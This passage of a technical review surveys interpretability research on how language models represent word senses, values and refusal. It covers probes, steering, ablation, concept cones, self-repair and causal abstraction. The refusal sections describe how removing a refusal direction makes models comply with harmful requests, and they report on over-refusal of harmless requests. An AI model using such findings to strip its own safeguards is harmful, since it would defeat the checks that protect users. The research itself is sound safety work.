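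The best-scoring depth varied by model. On English words, GPT-2 small peaked at 9.6 three quarters of the way through its layers, the largest GPT-2 at 15.8 in its final layer, and Llama-3.1-8B at 16.9 in the first third of its layers. DeBERTa-v3-large scored highest, at 25.3. It has only 434 million parameters but processes text in both directions. Access to the words after a homonym probably helps, though other bidirectional models scored lower than Llama.

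Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the distance between two uses of a homonym as one minus the cosine similarity of their representations. The figures are averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
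| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The representations of the two uses move apart through the layers and then partly back together, but the next-word predictions decoded from each layer keep diverging until the last one. The researchers also copied the word's activation from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. After a swap in a late layer, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence the activation came from. For homonyms, the match after a swap in an early layer was 23% to 34%.

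The figures for middle layers, between 66% and 79%, are better evidence than the late-layer figure that the activation carries the information the model needs. A model computes its next word from the activation on the current one, so a swap near the end leaves few layers that could change the result.

How much of the distance comes from meaning is also unclear. Scott and colleagues found much smaller distances in control pairs like "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where the same word changes position. But unlike the homonym sentences, the control sentences share all their words, so part of the difference could come from wording. Also, one of their examples begins "The bank of the river", where nothing before "bank" mentions a river. Ma and colleagues address the wording problem by comparing uses with different meanings against uses with the same meaning, which also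 differ in wording. They too find a rise and later decline in Llama and Qwen models. The decline is therefore fairly well supported in these two families, but the location of the peak depends on the model and the measure. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) had likewise found that lower layers of Llama 2 encoded word meaning more strongly than higher ones.

It is less clear whether related senses stay closer together than unrelated ones. Scott and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds. In GPT-2's middle layers, the distance was 0.19 for related senses and 0.22 for unrelated ones. But their related senses were pairs like the two kinds of mouse or cloud, which are more distantly related than the senses of "consent". Liu notes that people process such distant, metaphorical senses much like homonyms.

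Older studies suggest that relatedness between senses does matter. In *RAW-C* (2021), people gave median relatedness ratings of 4 to uses with the same sense, 2 to different but related senses and 0 to unrelated ones. *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (2020) found the same ordering of related and unrelated senses in BERT, with more scatter. *Shades of meaning* (2023) found that the uses of a polysemous word, taken together, may spread more widely than those of a homonym. This is compatible with the ordering, since many neighbouring senses can together span a wide range.

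SAEs also separate the senses of a word, and in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) they did this better from around the sixth layer onward. Separate latents for medical and sexual consent would still be weak evidence that the model uses separate variables for them, because larger dictionaries readily split a concept by domain.

### The word, the topic and the judgement

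These experiments all begin with a written word. But a rule such as "respect people's consent" is about whether somebody consented, which a text can describe without using the word "consent". Six short passages separate the possible targets.

| Passage | Word | Topic | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| She consented to the operation. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She never consented to the operation. | Yes | Yes | No |
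| The surgeon explained the risks, and she told him to go ahead. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The surgeon operated although she had told him to stop. | No | Yes | No |
| "Consent" comes after "consensus" in the dictionary. | Yes | No | – |
| The train was late. | No | No | – |

A variable for the word is high on the first, second and fifth passages, a variable for the topic is high on the first four, and a variable for the judgement is high only on the first and third. If a researcher contrasts the first passage with the last, all three variables pass her test. If she contrasts the third with the fourth, the word and topic variables fail, but a variable for obeying instructions, or for things going well, would still pass. To rule those out, she would need further pairs in which someone agrees to something harmful or refuses something beneficial.

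To find out whether the model represents the judgement with the same variable across domains, she can train a probe on medical cases like the third and fourth passages and test it on data protection cases. In one, a user reads what a shop will do with her address and switches the setting on; in another, the shop switches it on without telling her. A probe that relied on mentions of surgeons and operations would do no better than guessing on these cases, but one that had found a general variable would still work.

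### Values with and without a prompt

Context includes the instructions a model receives. Su and colleagues looked for value neurons by describing the value in the prompt, while Jin and colleagues derived their value vectors without such a prompt. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026), Han, Lim and colleagues tested whether the two approaches find the same thing. They studied how the model itself expresses Schwartz's ten values, which don't include consent, rather than how it judges a passage.

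Researchers had models answer 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots, both with no special instructions and with a prompt to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. Within each condition, the researchers calculated a direction for every value from the difference in means between the two groups of answers. The unprompted and prompted directions for the same value had a positive cosine similarity but were not identical.

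To see what each direction contributes by itself, the researchers removed its overlap with the other and steered with the remainder. The table gives the average increase in value scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
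| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted remainder keeps about three quarters of its effect, while the unprompted remainder keeps about a quarter. In free answers, both keep about half. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the prompted remainder was stronger in both formats.

The researchers then selected the neurons whose output contributed most to the plane of the two directions. They sorted these by whether they pushed along what the directions share, what is particular to the unprompted one, or what is particular to the prompted one. If the neurons pointed at random within the plane, the three groups would be equally large. The shared group was the largest at every cut-off, ranging from 5,663 to 36,929 neurons. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the questionnaire score in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.44 on average,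 compared with 0.39 for the unprompted group and 0.86 for the prompted group. In a smaller Qwen model, amplifying any of the groups lowered the average score. Automated descriptions identified a value-related meaning for only 5% to 9% of the selected neurons.

The groups of neurons seem to differ in whether they respond to a topic or to particular words. Some neurons specific to unprompted achievement responded to mentions of personal projects, effort and setbacks, while those specific to prompted security responded more to words like "warning" and "threat".

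However, much of what prompting adds to a direction is not specific to any one value. Han and colleagues subtracted each unprompted direction from its prompted counterpart and found an average cosine of 0.48 between the ten differences. They interpret what the differences have in common as compliance with instructions. The parts that the prompted and unprompted directions share roughly reproduced the circle in which Schwartz's theory arranges the values, but the differences did not. The two directions for security can therefore differ because the prompted one also includes compliance with the prompt, even if the model does not have two variables for security.

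### One variable or a family

The test that trains a consent probe on hospital cases and applies it to websites can be extended to distinguish a single consent variable from a family of related variables. Suppose that in every domain, the average activations for cases with and without consent are 3 units apart along some direction, and activations vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1 in all directions. If both kinds of case are equally common, a probe trained and tested in one domain classifies 93% of cases correctly.

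The domains might all share one direction, or they might have unrelated directions at right angles to each other. Each domain's direction might also be an equal mix of a component common to all domains and a component specific to that domain, so that any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. The probe's expected scores differ among these three cases, assuming the researcher resets its threshold for each new domain.

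| Test | One direction | Partly shared | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical probe on data-protection cases | 93% | 77% | 50% |
| Probe trained on many domains, tried on a new one | 93% | 86% | 50% |
| Fresh probe in the new domain, after removing the many-domain direction | 50% | 86% | 93% |

The first test is the easiest to run but the hardest to interpret, because a probe trained on hospital cases may rely partly on signatures and forms. That alone could lower its score on websites to 77%, even if the model has only one variable for consent. Training on many domains averages out such cues. Removing the resulting direction then shows whether the new domain has its own features that still distinguish consent from its absence.

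A model can compute a single variable by different rules in different contexts. Suppose someone agrees to something on Monday and withdraws her agreement on Tuesday. If she agreed to receive a newsletter, she no longer consents, but if she signed a lease, she is usually still bound. A variable that records only whether someone said yes has the same value in both cases. A variable for valid consent should be low for the newsletter and high for the lease along the same direction, so the model has to apply different rules in earlier layers.

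If the results match the middle column, the researcher still has to find out what the domain-specific parts represent. In Han and colleagues' study, part of the remainder was compliance. For medical consent, the domain-specific part might represent only the presence of a signed form, which she could check with examples of patients who signed under threat.

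## Steering and ablation experiments: one direction, a cone or a shared core

A probe can show that a layer carries information about consent, but the model may never use that information. To test whether it does, researchers add a direction to the activations (steering) or remove one (ablation), which makes the reading along that direction zero for every text, and see how the output changes. Researchers have steered models with directions for moral foundations and other values, but the most thorough experiments concern refusal, where a model declines a user's request.

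### Why refusal, and where the comparison with consent fails

Refusal is easy to score because developers train models to decline certain requests, models tend to do so in stock phrases, and public datasets supply requests that a model should or shouldn't decline.

But finding a common pathway for refusal would be little reason to expect one for consent, because refusal is something a model does and consent is something a text can describe. All refusals end in the same kind of output, so whatever causes them has to converge somewhere before the reply. A model can use its grasp of consent to produce many kinds of output, as when it answers a legal question, continues a novel or decides whether to pass on a photograph. A variable for consent should also sort the cases a text describes, with a high value when a patient agreed and a low one when she didn't. A variable for refusal can sort only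 the model's own replies, and researchers judge it mainly by whether it makes the model refuse. Harmfulness is a closer parallel to consent, because a variable for it sorts requests.

### One variable, many directions

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. "Single" could mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that no other direction can.

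Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation's component along a direction *r* is above 1. A harmful request produces the activation 2*r*, and a harmless one produces zero. By stipulation, this model has exactly one variable for refusal. Let *b* be another direction whose cosine with *r* is 0.5.

Adding 3 units of *b* to the harmless request raises the reading along *r* by 1.5, so the model refuses. Adding enough of any direction with a positive cosine with *r* would also work, and half of all directions have one. Removal is a stricter test, because a researcher can't remove more of *b* than the activation contains. The harmful activation extends 1 unit along *b*, and removing that unit lowers the reading along *r* from 2 to 1.5, so the model still refuses. In this example, removing a direction reduces the reading by a fraction equal to the direction's squared cosine with *r*, which is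 a quarter for *b*.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of subtracting averages. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

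They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone of *N* dimensions starts from *N* directions at right angles, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, and contains every combination

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ,

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions this is a quarter of a plane, such as all the compass bearings between north and east. In three it resembles the corner of a room. The definition excludes negative values because they could work against refusal.

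Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They drew 256 directions from each cone to check that the directions controlled refusal. As the number of dimensions grew, more directions had only a weak effect, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the advantage of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

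A single variable could explain why adding any of these directions triggers refusal, since five directions at right angles can all have a cosine of about 0.45 with *r*. It is harder to explain why removing any of them stops refusal. The squared cosines of directions at right angles add up to at most 1, so five directions can't all remove more than a fifth of the reading. In the example, refusal stops once the reading has halved, and at most two of the directions could each halve it. The cones therefore suggest something more complicated than one reading and a threshold, unless losing a fifth of the reading is enough to stop refusal. The example is only a rough guide, since small reductions can compound over the layers of a real model.

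### Representational independence

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers compute new activations from earlier ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the one computed from the difference in means. Removing either direction lowered the activation along the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition. Two directions *u* and *v* are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

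cos(*h*, *u*) = cos(*h*₋ᵥ, *u*) and cos(*h*, *v*) = cos(*h*₋ᵤ, *v*),

where *h* is the normal activation and *h*₋ᵥ is the activation that results when the researcher removes *v*. In other words, removing one direction does not change how strongly the activations express the other.

With this condition added, the search still produced several directions that controlled refusal much better than random ones. Each new direction was roughly independent of the earlier ones, though later directions had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing one. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

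There is good evidence that the directions contribute separately to refusal, but two independent directions could represent different reasons for refusing and both feed into one later variable that determines whether the model refuses. The search also trained every direction to produce the same target replies, which the researchers acknowledge may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. It could even find directions along which activations hardly vary in normal use. Specially constructed text did change activations along one of the independent directions, but ordinary text might not.

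### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal drawn from four public datasets:

- Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice.
- Two concern the model's limits. "Unsupported" requests need abilities it lacks, and "humanizing" requests treat it as a person.
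- Two concern requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer.
- One, over-refusal, concerns harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The researchers computed a direction for each category by taking the difference in means between requests of that kind and harmless requests. They describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between these directions as typical, although nearly half of the 55 pairs in their table for Gemma 2 9B are above 0.6. Hate speech and help with crimes had the most similar directions, with a cosine of 0.92. The directions for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.06. When they drew new samples of requests from a single category, the resulting directions had cosines of 0.97 or more, so the choice of requests explains little of the difference between categories.

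Moderate cosines between the categories' directions are weak evidence that the categories share a refusal component. Ten of the 11 categories use the same pool of harmless requests, and a shared comparison set can raise the cosines even between unrelated concepts, as it did in Reblitz-Richardson's study.

Joad and colleagues then steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with each direction. They used 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of each set. At full steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and 93% of the harmless ones. Results in Llama and Qwen were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and none in Qwen.

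They interpret refusal under steering as a single control knob that any of the directions can turn. That interpretation depends partly on the steering strength they chose, since directions can't differ much when the model refuses nearly everything. Their appendix gives results for weaker steering, where the trade-offs are similar across directions but not identical. At three tenths of full strength, the humanizing and over-refusal directions both led Gemma to refuse 95% of the harmful requests, but it refused 38% of the harmless ones with the humanizing direction and 65% with the over-refusal direction.

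Which direction was used also affected the reasons models gave for refusing. With the humanizing direction, all of Gemma's refusals in a sample of 25 harmful requests cited the limits of an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% expressed confusion. The pattern was less clear in Llama and Qwen, where the humanizing direction most often led to refusals on safety grounds. At least in Gemma, refusal counts alone don't capture a difference that is obvious from reading the replies.

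### Refusals that remain without the safety direction

Removing a direction gave less uniform results. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen, Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety refusals, then tested each model on 47 requests per category that Gemma had previously refused. Gemma still refused at most 15% of the requests in the safety and over-refusal categories, but between 34% and 45% in the other four. The researchers put the remaining refusals in those four categories at roughly 30% to 50% across the three models, but the figure for incomplete requests was only 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. Only the Gemma figures measure a change, because Llama and Qwen might not have refused these requests even with the direction intact.

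The remaining refusals are evidence that the safety direction is not the only cause of refusal. The other categories may depend on further variables, as Joad and colleagues propose. Alternatively, the safety direction could be an imperfect estimate of one common variable, so removing the direction would leave part of that variable in place.

In another test, they removed the directions of the 11 categories one at a time. No removal changed more than about 14% of Gemma's refusals, even though adding any one of the directions made it refuse almost everything. We would expect this asymmetry from the example with *r* and *b*. Adding enough of a direction that overlaps moderately with the right one can trigger refusal, but removing that direction makes little difference. A weak effect from removal can also mean that another component compensated for the loss.

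### A shared core

Joad and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 latents to see what the directions have in common. For each category, they ranked latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on harmless ones that the model answered. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 latents appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. The researchers call these latents a reusable core. They also found latents specific to one or a few categories, such as latents for legal disclaimers.

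The size of this core may be misleading. Usually only some tens of latents are active at one point in a text, and the researchers looked at a single point in each prompt, so a list of 1,000 may include many latents that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones. The steering results are better evidence, because bundles of the ten highest-ranked latents raised refusals for every category, while random bundles had a much weaker effect.

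The labels of the shared latents also varied with the examples GPT-4 was given. It labelled one latent "Commissioned public-harm communications" when given requests from all the datasets, but "Unsupported modality request" when given only requests beyond the model's abilities. If a latent for consent behaved the same way, a researcher might label it "signing a form" after looking at medical texts and "accepting terms" after looking at websites.

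A different method also suggests that refusal directions converge. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used three methods to obtain refusal directions in each of two small models. The cosines between these directions were only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced which connections between the model's components carried each direction's effect. In Gemma 2 2B, about 10% of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect. The sets for different directions overlapped by about 90% or more. One direction's set also transmitted most of another's effect, while a random set twice as large transmitted less than a tenth.

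Directions that look quite different can thus act through nearly the same mechanisms. Some overlap was inevitable because all three methods targeted the same kind of reply and intervened at the same layer. The shared mechanisms could represent refusal, or they could produce sentences like "I can't help with that" without representing refusal itself.

### Judging harm and refusing

Most of these directions come from comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. The two groups differ in both harmfulness and the model's response. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated these properties by using the model's mistakes, where it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

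In three models, activations at the last token of the user's request seem to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful. Activations at the end of the whole prompt, after some formatting tokens, seem to reflect mainly whether the model will refuse. When the model would answer a harmful request, the activations at the first point mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the second they resembled those for harmless requests that it would also answer. Harmless requests that the model would refuse showed the reverse pattern, resembling other harmless requests at the first point and harmful requests that it would also refuse at the second.

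Zhao and colleagues derived a direction from each point and added it to harmless requests. Llama 3 8B then refused up to 94% of requests with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. Both would count as "the refusal direction" by this test, but their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction was much less effective at producing refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.

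To tell the directions apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Judging a request to be harmful then leads to "Certainly", whereas a tendency to refuse favours "No". When they steered harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the answers began to change from "No" to "Certainly". The answers generally stayed "No" when they steered along the refusal direction. The two directions can't represent the same thing, since they can have opposite effects. The refusal direction may represent little more than a preference for negative replies.

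In an appendix, Joad and colleagues also compared refused with answered requests separately among harmless and harmful requests. The direction from harmless requests had a cosine of about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, and the direction from harmful requests had a cosine of about 0.47 with it. The two new directions had a cosine of only 0.28 with each other, although both should isolate refusal because each comparison holds harmfulness fixed. Noise explains part of this difference, since repeated estimates of the direction from harmless requests had a cosine of only 0.77 with each other. The rest suggests that declining a harmless request differs internally from declining a harmful one.

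The two studies seem to disagree about whether refusal has one direction because they covered different kinds of refusal. Zhao and colleagues studied only safety refusals, and found that refusal directions were similar across types of harm, while harmfulness directions varied more. Joad and colleagues also studied other refusals. Among their six safety categories, all the cosines are above 0.5 and most are above 0.7. The near-right angles all involve non-safety refusals.

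### What successful steering establishes

If adding a direction makes a model refuse, that direction is sufficient to cause refusal at the strength tested. Other directions may be sufficient too, as with the two directions for care that Yu and colleagues tested, and the model may not normally use any of them to produce the behavior.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical version of the argument. For weak steering, the change in the model's output is approximately

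α*Jv*,

where *v* is the direction, α the strength, and *J* a matrix that gives the response of each output number to each entry of the activation. If some other direction *v*₀ has no effect, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*.

Adding any amount of *v*₀ gives another vector with the same effect, so there are infinitely many.

The proof needs a direction that has no effect on any text, but *J* changes from text to text. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many such directions exist because activations vary mostly within a small subspace. But adding a direction along which activations rarely vary could still affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether these directions are the same as the ones that have no effect.

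Their experiments covered five traits, including formality and politeness, in two models. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector usually changed the trait scores by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. In a separate check, they made the addition as long as the steering vector, and in Qwen2.5-3B it changed the raw outputs about as much as steering had. The two interventions were therefore equivalent only in their effect on the trait scores, and a broader measure would have shown a difference.

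Even if the argument succeeds, the model may have only one variable for the trait. In the example with *r*, adding a vector at right angles to *r* to a steering vector leaves the reading along *r* unchanged, so infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect even though the model bases its decision on that single reading.

### Tests that could separate the candidates

Researchers can adapt Zhao and colleagues' extra question to test candidate directions for consent, by asking the model about something the candidates should affect differently. Suppose a passage says that a surgeon operated on a Monday, although the patient had told him to stop. A researcher adds a candidate direction and asks the model three questions. The table gives the expected answers if the direction represented exactly what the first column lists.

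| Direction added | Did she consent? | Did the surgeon wrong her? | Was it a Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | No |
| Consent | Yes | No | No |
| A tendency to say yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Things going well | No | No | No |

If the researcher asked only whether the patient consented, they could mistake a tendency to say yes for a change towards consent. The second question distinguishes the two, because a change towards consent should turn its answer from yes to no. The third question tests whether steering also changes unrelated answers.

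She also needs to limit the strength, because adding enough of a direction that only partly overlaps with the right one can produce the right answers. She can do this by taking two passages that differ only in whether the patient agreed and copying the reading along the candidate direction from one to the other. In the refusal example, copying the reading along *r* from the harmful request to the harmless one raises it to the full value of 2, and the model refuses. Copying the reading along *b* raises the reading along *r* only to 0.5, and the model still complies. So *b* fails the test, even though adding enough of it would trigger refusal.

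## Redundant components and competing causal explanations

Removing a component may change little even when the model relies on it, because other parts of the model can compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. A researcher may therefore discard the right candidate for "consent" because removing it seemed to do nothing. If she then finds several candidates that can each perform the same function, she may conclude too quickly that the model has no single variable for consent.

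### Backups, suppressors and copies

Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the model's score for the answer "she consented", but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3. A second component may be a backup that adds 0.7 only when the first is missing. Or it may be a suppressor that subtracts 0.7 in response to the first and stops when the first is removed. A model could also have two full copies of a component, each sufficient by itself, as in the earlier example of overdetermination. The table gives the score in each case.

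| Components in place | With a backup | With a suppressor | With two full copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Second only | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| First only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the second component is a backup or a suppressor, removing the first lowers the score by 0.3 instead of 1.0, so the model repairs 0.7 of the loss. Only a backup is a second source of the answer, so self-repair alone doesn't show that a model has a second copy of anything. Removing only the second component distinguishes the two cases, because the score rises if that component is a suppressor and stays the same if it is a backup.

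### Backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Some attention heads, the "name movers", copy this name to the output. Others normally don't, but start doing so when researchers disable the name movers. A third group makes the right answer less likely.

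In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin by which the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Removing the three main name movers reduced this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their normal output, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

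These backups are already partly active in the intact model, but Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable there from an irrelevant component by its activation, the effect of removing it or the output's sensitivity to small changes in it. Their method therefore ranks heads by how much each head's effect grows when the main heads are removed. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The 94% fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular.

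The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The researchers also tested the method on heads that continue repeated text, in eight other models. The selected heads completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next heads of the same kind in only five.

### How much of self-repair is replacement

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* by disabling one layer at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late layers of neurons that normally lowered the leading answer's score also lowered it less. Around the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model's developers had not used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during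 training, so self-repair doesn't depend on dropout.

Almost all of the response at layer 23 of 32, where it was most predictable, came from weaker suppression. Much of the hydra effect is therefore not evidence of a second source.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. The models compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but this repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution. Rushing and Nanda suggest, as a rough guide, that normalisation may account for 30% of the repair. Removing a head tends to shorten the activation, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. If the length falls by 2%, a score of 15 rises by about 0.3, even though no component has taken over the head's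 work.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair is a fixed response that already operates in the intact model. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by steps, from normal (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to that of the opposite statement (λ = −1), and fitted a line to each later unit's contribution:

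*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 later units. It was negative in 52 of those 68, so these units contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. These results are hard to reconcile with units that switch on only after damage. However, the researchers had selected units associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

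Ahmad and colleagues conclude that removing a component releases opposition that was already there. One unit in Gemma 2 9B did oppose the right answer in the intact model, with a contribution of −2.1. But a negative slope alone does not establish opposition. If the backup and the suppressor in the table respond linearly, the backup's contribution rises from 0 to 0.7 as the signal disappears, and the suppressor's rises from −0.7 to 0. Both have a slope of −0.7, so only the intercept, "own", distinguishes them.

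Ahmad and colleagues also found negative slopes in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name circuit. But by Gong and colleagues' measure, the backups in that circuit jointly supported the right answer even before the removal, so at least some of the repair seems to come from a second source.

The same framework shows that setting a component to zero may not be neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Its neutral value is 5, so a false statement lowers it by one unit. Setting it to zero lowers it by five, which may act on later layers as an exaggerated signal that the statement is false. Zeroing a consent neuron could likewise produce a strong signal that nobody consented.

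### Self-repair in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on the task with Mary and John. In each model, the heads removed had together directly contributed 0.5 to the margin. The smallest model made up the whole loss, but in the largest about 0.38 of it remained. One reason is that the largest model had less suppression to release. Its suppressing heads took away about 5% of the final margin, compared with 25% in the smallest model.

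Backups still mattered in the largest model. When the researchers caused a loss of about 0.85 and prevented selected heads from responding, the damage grew by 0.30. But 34 heads were needed to account for 90% of the positive response, compared with one in the model with 1 billion parameters. The backup in a large model may therefore consist of dozens of components that each contribute a little.

These results come from one simple task, and even the largest Pythia model is small by current standards. None of the studies removes a variable for a value concept. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether self-repair restores features or only the scores of particular answers.

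### When a patch wakes a dormant pathway

The previous section proposed copying the reading along a candidate direction from one passage to another, which limits how strongly a researcher can intervene on the model. This method can still succeed for the wrong reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 argument by Makelov and colleagues that patching a subspace, which means replacing only part of an activation, can create an illusion by activating an alternative pathway.

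Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if a patient agreed and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but if it rose above 0.4, later layers would make the model answer "she consented". A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71). The reading along it is 0.71 when the patient agreed and 0 when she refused, so the direction looks like a good candidate for representing consent. The researcher then copies the 0.71 reading into the refusal passage, which changes the activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The model answers that she consented because the second number is now above 0.4.

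The model never uses this direction on ordinary text. One half of it carries information that later layers don't use, and the other half can change the answer but isn't affected by consent. Copying the whole activation, (1, 0), shows this, because the second number stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change.

Other researchers contest the claim about dormant pathways, as Ahmad and colleagues note. One reason for doubt is that a genuine direction can also have one part that later layers read and another that they don't use. If agreement normally moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), copying the reading gives exactly (1, 1), and the patch reproduces what happens on ordinary text. In an intermediate case, agreement normally produces (1, 0.1), and the patch raises the second number to 0.55, more than five times its usual value. The model does use this pathway, but the patch exaggerates its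 effect enough to change the answer. Researchers can check for this by measuring how much the part that later layers read normally varies with agreement.

### Matching whole algorithms to a network

Researchers also use causal abstraction to test hypotheses about entire algorithms. They propose an algorithm with intermediate variables and use an alignment map to specify which part of the activation carries each variable. They then swap these parts between texts and count how often the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

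Two algorithms can both get a perfect score. Suppose a layer records whether a patient said yes and whether she was free to refuse, and the model answers "valid consent" if both are true. The obvious algorithm uses these two variables. Another algorithm keeps "said yes" but replaces "free" with "exactly one of the two is true", and answers "valid consent" when "said yes" is true and "exactly one of the two is true" is false.

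| Said yes | Free to refuse | Exactly one is true | Valid consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the map can be any function, it can label the four activations with the rival algorithm's variables as easily as with the obvious ones. If we replace the value of "exactly one" in the second row with the 0 from the last row, the rival algorithm predicts valid consent. Under the map, the activation with the labels 1 and 0 is the one in the first row, so the swap inserts that activation and the model answers "valid consent". Every other swap succeeds in the same way.

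In 2025, Sutter and colleagues reported the much more general result that nearly any algorithm can be matched to nearly any network if the alignment map is unrestricted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites their work as evidence that causal abstraction can produce explanations even for random networks. A perfect score with an unrestricted map therefore reflects the map's flexibility and is very weak evidence about the model.

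Restricting how activations map to an algorithm's variables can make a causal explanation somewhat informative again by ruling out some rivals. If each variable must lie along a direction, the rival algorithm fails. The four activations are the corners of a square, and "exactly one" is true at two opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The restriction has some independent support, since later layers begin by multiplying activations by weights, which amounts to measuring them along directions. But it would be too strict for features like the days of the week, which can lie on a circle.

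A researcher can also fit the map on some texts and test it on others, for which a lookup table would have no entries. They can get a baseline by running the same procedure on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random copies are enough to reach the conventional 5% significance level, because the smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/21. The paper also notes that, if some explanation fits exactly, further interventions can rule out competing explanations but never add new ones.

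Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't always leave only one. Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched an XOR network and found many incompatible explanations, even among the smallest ones that worked.

### From many locations to many variables

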